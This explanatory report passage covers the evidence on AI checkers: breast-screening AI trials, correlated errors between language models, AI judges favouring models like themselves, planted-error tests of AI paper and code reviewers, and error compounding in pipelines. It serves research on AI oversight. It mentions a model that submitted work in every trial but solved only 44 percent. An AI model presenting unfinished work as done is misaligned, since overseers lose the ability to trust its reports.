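Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. This difference is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Adding the interval cancers gives 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The control group probably has many similar cancers that will only be found at a later screening, and finding such cancers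 early may well save lives. But some of the additional cancers might never have caused trouble. Results from the next round of screening would help to separate the two explanations.

Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of reading errors, because some tumours are invisible on the x-ray or grow quickly after it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37. Random assignment should divide the unavoidable cases evenly between the groups, but those cases still dilute any difference. If the Swiss share applied to MASAI, only about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers would have been visible on the mammogram. A 20 percent rise in the total, about 19 cases, would then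 mean that readers were overlooking nearly two thirds more visible tumours.

### ScreenTrustCAD

In MASAI, AI determined which women got a second reader. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' findings. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's findings.

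Because the researchers knew which readers had flagged each case, they could work out what would have happened with any combination of readers, without needing separate groups of women.

| Readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

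The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. Together, the AI and one radiologist missed eight that the other radiologist caught. The AI alone found slightly fewer cancers than the two radiologists, so its advantage as a partner came from making different mistakes, as the formula for joint errors would predict.

This design can't compare interval cancers, because every woman had all three readers and a tumour that only the AI detected was treated before it could become one. The trial also probably underestimated the AI. Dembrower and colleagues think that when only the AI had flagged a case, the radiologists in the discussion leaned towards dismissing it because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, although the researchers say the company had no part in the design or analysis.

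Which radiologist the AI replaces also matters. In the simulation in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so the researchers expected that fewer cancers would be found when AI replaced the second reader.

### British results and the EDITH trial

GEMINI, one of two British studies published in March 2026, used AI in Aberdeen as an additional check after two human readers had finished. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* that among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the human readers had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Four of the 11 had already been through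 arbitration, so the additional check caught mistakes by the arbitration panel as well as by the readers.

The study also estimates that reading work could fall by up to 31 percent if AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a case was clear. This estimate came from a simulation, which can't show how the first reader would behave if no other person read the case after them.

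Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, tested the company's AI on older mammograms from 115,973 women, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader, the first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the humans had flagged. These figures count flags before arbitration, and an arbitration panel might have dismissed some of the 231. In Aberdeen, radiologists dismissed 96 percent of the cases that only the AI had flagged.

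Researchers plan to include 660,000 women at 30 centres in EDITH, a much larger British trial. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH*, one group will have standard double reading. In the second group, AI will look for cancers after a human expert has read the images, and in the third, AI will first sort the images by risk. A person will read every image, and the researchers will follow the women for a further four years. The trial registry still listed EDITH as not yet recruiting in November 2025 (ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025)).

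### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

All of these designs keep a radiologist who can overrule the AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran what amounts to a planted-error test of how well radiologists do this. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong on purpose.

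The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers, 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers and 45.5 percent for very experienced readers.

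These are alarming drops, but the experiment was small and artificial. The 27 participants were split by experience into groups averaging nine people. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, no patient depended on the answer, and a wrong category doesn't always mean a wrong decision about recall. The result is good evidence that automation bias affects even experts, but a poor basis for estimating how many cancers it would cause a screening programme to miss.

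Experience may protect readers from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, with and without AI. False AI findings cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30. Warnings and encouragement seem to have less effect. A pilot study of mammography readers, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested several ways of shaping readers' attitudes to AI beforehand and found no significant difference between the methods.

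MASAI's radiologists were told to recall all the women the software placed in the highest-risk 1 percent, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39 percent of them. This shows that they could resist the software's false alarms, but not that they could resist false reassurance, which is the more dangerous error in screening.

MASAI's design encouraged radiologists to rely on low scores. Hernström and colleagues showed them the score, hoping to create a "beneficial bias" that would make them quicker to clear low-risk images and slower to clear high-risk ones. If the program gives a tumour a low score, the woman loses her second reader and the remaining one has a reason to look less carefully. The interval-cancer results suggest that this risk didn't outweigh the benefits overall.

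Trust may also grow over time. In an interim report on about 80,000 of the women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) found a 20 percent increase in cancer detection, compared with 29 percent for the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more. Greater trust would have helped while the program was working well, but it would also make a later fault harder to notice.

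### What the trial averages can hide

A systematic error in a screening program would probably affect one type of tumour, one group of women or one kind of scanner, so an average could easily hide it.

Lobular cancer is the most interesting candidate in MASAI for a type that the program may score too low. It can be subtle on a mammogram and is more likely than the most common type to become an interval cancer. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, or 23 percent fewer, while they found more of the other types with AI. An earlier Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI. Low scores for lobular tumours would produce this pattern. But the numbers are small, and chance could explain the difference (the confidence interval runs from 52 percent fewer to 23 percent more). A retrospective study also did not find that lobular cancers get low scores. If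 the true difference is 23 percent, a trial would need more than three times as many women as MASAI to distinguish it from chance.

EDITH will be big enough in total, but it will test five AI systems, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. If the centres are split evenly among them, each system will have about 132,000 women across the three groups, not many more than MASAI had. A fault in one system could therefore still go unnoticed.

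In MASAI, opposite changes in false alarms at different ages nearly cancelled out. The two groups had almost the same number of false alarms overall, but from age 60 upwards the rate was higher with AI, so it must have been lower among younger women.

The evidence on breast density is more encouraging. Dense tissue makes tumours harder to see, but Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved with AI at every level of density. In extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*).

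MASAI can't show whether the AI works equally well across ethnic groups, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues compared ethnic groups and levels of deprivation in Britain and found no systematic disparities, but some of the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's. At the study's average cancer rate, that group would have had about 20 cancers, so a difference of one detected cancer could account for the whole gap.

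### New scanners and new software versions

Equipment changes are a better-documented source of systematic error. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the AI would have recalled 6.3 percent of women scanned on one manufacturer's older machine but 10.9 percent of those scanned on its newer one. Only 4,692 women, about 4 percent of the total, were scanned on the newer machine, so the problem is not visible in the overall rate of 6.5 percent.

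The researchers had a similar problem when they ran the system on current mammograms at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had used images from 2016 to set its threshold, the score above which it flags a case. In 2023 it flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. They warn that results vary so much from week to week that a gradual change would be hard to detect.

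In Aberdeen, earlier research had shown that changes to imaging software could alter the AI's performance, so the hospital paused such changes for the duration of GEMINI. That was sensible for a study, but no hospital can put off these changes forever. The AI's supplier had also recommended recalibrating the AI first, but the researchers didn't have time.

The AI also changes between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with the newer version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0 percent to 44.5 percent. The upgrade therefore mainly improved the scores of cancers that human readers were already catching.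 A hospital that looked only at screen-detected cancers would overestimate how much the upgrade had improved the AI as a check on those readers.

Faults can also arise before the AI receives an image. In GEMINI, an old coding error ended the connection after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of those eligible, never reached the AI. The women came to no harm because two people were still reading every mammogram.

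### Keeping the check testable

The MASAI trial could thoroughly test replacing the second reader because random assignment took very few resources and the cancer registry recorded later diagnoses among women whom screening had cleared. Removing the second reader was also acceptable because a radiologist still read every image. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which received standard reading instead.

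Some of these conditions disappear when a programme adopts AI for everyone, as many Swedish regions have begun to do. There is then no control group, and a change in interval cancers over the years could have other causes. Removing the last human reader would make the problem worse, because doctors would never see most mammograms. ScreenTrustCAD's figures still make AI-only reading look attractive, with almost as many cancers found and about half the recalls.

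A programme could keep a control group by giving a random share of low-scoring examinations a second human reader, but this would find few errors. In ScreenTrustCAD, the second radiologist caught about one cancer per 7,000 women that both the AI and the first radiologist had missed, so 10,000 extra readings a year might find one or two. Interval cancers are more common, at about 155 per 100,000 women based on MASAI's figures. If staff recorded the AI score, tumour type, scanner and software version for each one, they could look for clusters.

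The drawback is the delay of up to two years. When a program starts flagging too many women, the problem becomes obvious within weeks, as it did in London. If a program started missing tumours, the recall rate would fall, and managers could easily mistake that for an improvement. For a faster warning, de Vries and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider realistic breast phantoms, artificial breasts that staff can x-ray after any change to a scanner. If the phantoms contained imitation tumours, staff could see the same day whether the AI still flagged them.

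## Experiments with AI models that check other models

It can take two years to learn which cancers a screening programme missed. Language model researchers can learn what a checker misses much faster, because they can give it questions with known answers or insert the mistakes themselves. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how often an AI checker misses an AI decider's errors. Computer scientists faced the same problem forty years ago, when they hoped that separately written programs would catch one another's mistakes.

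### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer as correct. Two sound versions can outvote a faulty third. The success of spare parts in hardware suggested the idea, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Machine parts wear out independently, so a spare will usually work when the original fails. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and two programmers can easily make the same mistake.

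Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later wrote in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

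When supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent. Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, a majority will fail together on about three inputs in a million. If instead, whenever one program fails, each of the others has a 10 percent chance of failing too, a majority will fail together on between 100 and 300 inputs in a million. That is more than 30 times as many as under independence, but still fewer than the 1,000 on which a single program would fail.

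Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently when those programs must almost never fail. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, they will both fail on one input in 10 billion. Testers would need to run about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure to be reasonably sure the rate is that low. Deciders at a benefits agency, by contrast, get several cases in a hundred wrong, so their joint errors are common enough to count.

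N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. An organisation that buys a second AI model to check its first is similarly betting that the two will fail on different cases.

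### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

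On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 percent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a customer could have bought one to check the other without suspecting that the check would be almost worthless.

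This measure helps determine a judge's miss rate. Suppose an AI judge marks another model's work by answering each question itself and comparing answers. The other model gets 1,000 of the Helm questions wrong, and the judge gets 500 of the same ones wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the judge would pass 167 of the 1,000 errors. If they matched 60 percent of the time, it would pass 300. When the only possible decisions are to approve or to refuse, each case has only one wrong answer, so the judge would pass all 500.

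When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and that two that were both one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74 percent.

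More accurate models also make fewer errors, which limits the harm this pattern does to AI checking. In the example above, suppose that a better judge shares only 300 of the 1,000 errors but chooses the same wrong answer on 74 percent of them. It would pass 222 errors, compared with 300 for the weaker judge. A better judge therefore helps, but less than its accuracy suggests. Flawed questions could also explain part of the pattern, since two good models might both give the right answer to a question whose official answer is wrong.

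### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Two models that are both right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore designed a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

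The observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options and averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

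Two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right, and assign 100 percent probability to every answer they choose, would both be right on 64 percent of questions if they were independent. They would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3 percent, so their expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

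Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

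The researchers also tested nine models as judges of 39 others. The judges read free-text answers to 8,707 questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

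Kim and colleagues found a related distortion, in which a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the errors they shared. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect. An organisation that uses an old model to check a new one could therefore measure a higher error rate when the new model improves.

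Their third experiment is closer to the decisions that agencies make. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and the researchers simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a model chosen at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but a claimant who appeals from one model to another should still expect a much lower chance of success than an independent review would give.

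Both studies used models from around 2024, which are much weaker than today's. The best evidence on newer models comes from tests with planted errors, which measure whether two checkers find the same mistakes. This is slightly different from what the two studies measured.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning, all newer than the models' training data, and prepared one clean copy and three altered copies of each. Nearly every altered copy contained four planted errors: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general fault, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical mistakes, so its altered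 copies had only the other three kinds. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

An AI model planted the errors by editing the papers' source files. One paper claimed a 200-fold speed-up, from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the model changed the 4 minutes to 6. In another paper, it changed 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract but left 14 in the main text. One of the citation errors changed an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays to a lower limit.

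The researchers compared twelve AI systems, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical uses models from three companies and must retrieve cited papers, test equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers with code. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, could also run code and look up papers but chose when to do so. The table gives the percentage of errors that four of the systems found, in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

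| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

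Even the best system in each field missed between 20 and 30 percent of the errors, and the worst of these four missed almost 90 percent. With the same model and tools, Claude Code found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when the prompt simply asked for a referee's report and 61 percent when it gave detailed instructions. An agency that shortens a checker's prompt after testing it would therefore need to test it again.

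False alarms matter too, because a checker that flags everything will find every error. The researchers measured the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly false. In machine learning, it was 4 percent for Skepthical and 12 to 23 percent for single models with detailed instructions. In astrophysics, it was 3 percent for Skepthical. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30 percent of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

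"Clean" means only that a copy has no planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, so an author would have a fair amount to read even if nearly all the flags had some basis.

### How far to trust the AI judges

Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also scored the benchmark by reading each review and voting on whether it had found each planted error. If they were unsure, or disagreed and the case remained ambiguous, one of them looked again with the whole paper. All three agreed on 93.5 percent of the first votes. The researchers checked whether any of the three favoured reviewers built on models from its own company, and found no sign of it.

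The researchers compared the AI judges with a human on only one astrophysics paper. One of the researchers scored the reviews of that paper without seeing the AI verdicts, and agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the AI judges credited a reviewer with finding an error that the human thought it had missed. The judges put the detection rate at 34.8 percent and the human put it at 31.1 percent, so the published miss rates may be slightly too low. The sample is tiny, but the judges had an easy task, since they knew what the error was and only had to check whether a review mentioned it.

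The false-alarm figures deserve less confidence because the judges had to decide whether a complaint about a real paper was justified without a list of planted errors to consult. For general issues, the correlation between any two judges' verdicts was 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 or more when they had the list. No human checked these verdicts. An AI checker in a benefits office also works without such a list.

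### A code-review result that disappeared

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran a smaller planted-error test on software that reviews code. In Kwon's system, two models from different families look for defects and verify each other's findings. Kwon had noticed in earlier use that accepting only findings that both families agreed on lowered the error rate but also cut the yield from 8 to 6. Kwon calls this "an anecdote, not a result" because it happened once and nobody tested it statistically.

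The mechanism is still plausible. If a checker discards every doubtful finding, the rest will be more accurate. But some of the discarded findings will be real, and the error rate of the rest doesn't measure how many.

In the main experiment, Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each review method three times on each piece. One pass found the defect in 14 of the 24 runs, and two passes, in which neither model saw the other's list, found it in 22. A standard test that treats the 24 runs as independent gives p = 0.017, which researchers would normally call significant.

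But the runs were not independent. Across all four methods, 21 of the 32 combinations of method and code gave the same result three times in a row, so the second and third runs added little information. Kwon therefore compared the methods one piece of code at a time. Two passes did better on five pieces, worse on none and tied on three. If the methods were equally good, five results in the same direction would occur by chance one time in 16 (p = 0.0625). Correcting for four comparisons raised the p-value to 0.25.

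A second apparent success weakened in the same way. A version of Kwon's two-pass method in which the models did see each other's lists found the defect in 18 runs, compared with 9 for a rival tool, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109. The rival tool had also returned nothing in seven of its runs. Two sets of first passes with identical prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 runs, so chance alone could change the results considerably.

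These results don't show that a second pass is useless. The second pass removed no defect that the first had found, and Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 pieces of code would be enough for a clearer answer. The same statistical problem arises when testing a checker for systematic errors. An agency that plants one misread rule in 500 files has tested the checker on one systematic error, not 500.

### Whether AI checkers beat people

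The paper-review benchmark had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found more. Some medical studies have compared AI judges with doctors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies in which language models judged medical text, most of it written by other models. On complex reasoning tasks, AI judges agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. In one project, the agreement score was 0.47 between AI judges and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

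An AI judge that matches a doctor this well at a fraction of the cost is useful. But agreement can't show that the AI is better than the doctor, because a judge that corrected the doctors' mistakes would score lower. Li and colleagues also warn that standard agreement scores can be high either because the judges are accurate or because they share the same gaps in knowledge. The risk is considerable in these studies, since 27 of the 49 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges, 36 did not test for bias, and 13 involved no human experts.

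The strongest evidence that an AI checker can outperform people still comes from breast screening, because biopsies verified cancers that AI programs in Stockholm and Aberdeen flagged after two human readers had missed them. Those programs do one narrow task on images, and radiologists had to confirm what they found. Language models that check written decisions have no comparable record yet.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

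Planting an error requires knowing the correct answer. The model that changed 4 minutes to 6 was told to make a mistake and could presumably have recognised the result as wrong, whereas a model that misreads a rule makes a mistake without detecting it. Planted errors therefore tend to leave out the mistakes that a decider and a checker are most likely to share. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not match the natural distribution.

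A planted error also tends to contradict something nearby. The changed running time no longer matched the 200-fold speed-up in the same sentence, so a careful reader could catch it without knowing any astrophysics. But if a benefits model misreads the rule on housing costs, it will apply the misreading throughout a decision, and the decision will be internally consistent.

The citation errors are the closest match to a misread rule in an otherwise consistent case file. A paper that misreports a source can be consistent throughout, and a reviewer may have to open the source to find the mistake. In astrophysics, no system except Skepthical found more than 27 percent of the citation errors, while several found 80 percent or more of the wrong numbers. The citation figure is probably the better guide to how well an AI checker would catch a misread rule if it read only the case file.

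Testers can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. For example, Michigan could insert into old files the averaged wages that its investigators once approved in thousands of cases. Such a test would show whether a checker recognises known faults, but it would not include undiscovered ones.

### Different models or different evidence

The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that using a checker from another company, the usual advice for avoiding shared errors, helps only a little. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they usually chose the same wrong answer, even if they came from different developers. Using more varied models can also reduce accuracy. In the researchers' hiring simulation, employers found the best applicants by using each company's latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

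The paper-review benchmark suggests that a better kind of variety comes from checkers that work in different ways. Skepthical and Claude Code had the same instructions and both used Claude Opus 4.7, though Skepthical also used other models. But Skepthical opened the cited papers, while Claude Code wrote scripts to check the arithmetic. In astrophysics, the correlation between the errors they found was only 0.27 overall and about 0.04, close to chance, for citations and numbers. Applying the joint error formula to these correlations and the detection rates gives a rough estimate of how well the two would perform together.

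| Astrophysics errors | Skepthical finds | Claude Code finds | At least one finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 98% | 73% |
| All types | 71% | 61% | 83% | 49% |

The last two columns show that results depend on how an organisation combines two checkers. If it acts when either one flags a decision, it finds 83 percent of the errors but must handle both sets of false alarms. If it acts only when both flag a decision, it gets fewer false alarms but misses half of the errors, more than either checker would miss alone. Kwon's loss of yield may have come from this second kind of rule.

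New evidence helps most when the checking model hasn't already learned the answer in training. In astrophysics, Skepthical's citation score was 20 points higher than Claude Code's. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models had learned enough of that literature in training to detect many of the errors without new evidence. A state's unpublished benefits manual or a wage record from last month is much more like the astrophysics case.

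The checker also has to use the evidence. Claude Code could have retrieved the cited papers but never did, according to its records. Even in Skepthical, the citation module failed mostly because it hadn't selected the faulty claim for checking. An agency that wants its checker to consult the statute should make that step required and log it.

Kwon cites another 2026 experiment that supports using different evidence rather than different models. Models that voted after reading the same evidence approved 62.9 percent of risky proposals, compared with 22.9 percent for a method that drew on independent sources. The figures are second-hand, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating the experiment on benefit claims or content appeals.

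### Human labels on a random sample

More evidence won't show how many errors a checker still misses. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each AI judge's verdicts with known correct answers, separately for every model it judges. In a decision system, that means having people decide randomly chosen cases without seeing either model's output.

Measuring how many errors a checker misses takes a lot of human work. If a decider gets 5 percent of cases wrong, people have to review a random sample of 1,000 to find about 50 errors. If the checker missed 15 of them, its measured miss rate is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues stopped after one paper because human scoring took so much effort. In the medical studies that involved people, the median number of experts was three.

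A small sample of decisions reviewed by people can correct the error rate from a much larger automated review, just as federal reviewers correct the states' error rates in food assistance. Suppose an AI checker reads 100,000 decisions and finds errors in 4 percent. People then review a random 1,000 of them and find errors in 6 percent, while the checker had found errors in 3.8 percent of the same 1,000. If the human rate rises by one point for each point the checker's rate rises, the best estimate for all the decisions is 6 + (4 − 3.8), or 6.2 percent. By that estimate, the checker's 4 percent is about a third too low.

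The correction is only as good as the reviewers' labels. Reviewers who learned the rules from the agency's manual, or from the AI's drafts, may repeat the misreading that the sample was meant to expose. Outside lawyers working from the statute would be slower and more expensive, but they would have a better chance of noticing the misreading.

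## How errors travel through automated stages

The experiments with AI checkers mostly paired one decider with one checker. An automated pipeline may have ten stages, and a mistake in any of them can make the final decision wrong. For instance, a benefits agency could use separate programs to read a payslip, work out which weeks it covers, classify the income and apply the rules, with an AI checker after each.

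### Ten stages at 95 percent

If each stage is right 95 percent of the time, and any single error makes the final decision wrong, ten stages get 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of cases right. Now add a checker after every stage. Let e be the share of cases that a stage gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the checker catches and repairs, and n the number of stages. Then:

share of cases right at the end = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

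| Checker after each stage | Errors left at each stage | Cases right after ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 1% | 90% |
| Catches 48% of errors | 2.6% | 77% |
| Catches 80% but spoils 1% of correct output | 1.95% | 82% |

The earlier checker, which shared a misread rule with the decider, actually catches 48 percent of errors. Over ten stages, that catch rate leaves 23 percent of decisions wrong, compared with 10 percent at a catch rate of 80 percent.

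The last row adds false alarms, which the formula leaves out. When the checker spoils 1 percent of correct output, the errors left at each stage nearly double, because correct output is much more common than errors. If the checker spoiled more than about 4.2 percent, the pipeline would do better without it.

All four rows assume that the stages fail independently. If the misread rule instead affects the same 2 percent of claimants at every stage, the pipeline gets 72 percent of cases right without a checker and 92 percent with one, because the shared errors repeatedly affect cases that are already wrong. An accuracy of 92 percent looks much better than 77 percent, but everyone in the 2 percent gets a wrong decision with or without the checker.

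### Which errors compound

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage system that uses AI models to find medical studies and combine their results. They do the same 60 percent calculation, then argue that it substantially overstates the problem. People correct errors at five points in their pipeline, and the statistical stages run ordinary software that doesn't add language-model errors. They also think many errors don't grow. For example, if the software wrongly excludes a study, that study is just missing. These are sensible reasons, but the system has no validation data yet, so its real accuracy could be above or below 60 percent.

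In the earlier cases, failing to send some of Aberdeen's mammograms to the AI did no harm, but Robodebt's later stages carried one false income figure into a debt and then into a recovery fee.

A missing item can cause harm because no later stage can examine it. If the software tends to exclude studies that report side effects in unusual words, the combined result will make the treatment look safer than it is, even though every remaining study is accurate. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) describes the same limit in programs that first select which files to examine, where later stages can't find a fault in a file that was left out.

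Lin and Yeh's system checks its selection of studies by running the same model twice and measuring how often the two runs agree. They call this test-retest reliability because it measures whether the model's decisions are stable, not whether they are right. A model that misread the selection criteria the same way both times would get a perfect score.

It is also risky for a later stage to treat finished work as correct. Jarmak reports a test of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved only 44 percent.

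### A pipeline that reads scientific papers

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed error figures for a working pipeline. The pipeline builds a database of measurements of how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. A language model, GPT-4o, extracts values from published papers, and a gate then accepts each value, holds it for review or rejects it. Later stages compare the values across papers and train a prediction model on them.

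In the latest run, the pipeline extracted 816 values from 43 papers. The gate accepted 414, held 215 and rejected 187. The researchers tested the pipeline against 303 values read by hand from 16 papers. Only 51 percent of the pipeline's values matched the hand-read ones in every field, and the pipeline found 48 percent of the hand-read values.

Requiring every field to match is a strict standard. In a check of an earlier run, the number was right 74 percent of the time, and nearly half of the false results were correct numbers with the wrong label, such as the wrong direction in the crystal. That kind of mistake would be just as serious in a benefits case. If a program copies a wage correctly but assigns it to the wrong month, it will produce the wrong benefit, and a checker that only looks for the figure in the payslip will miss the error.

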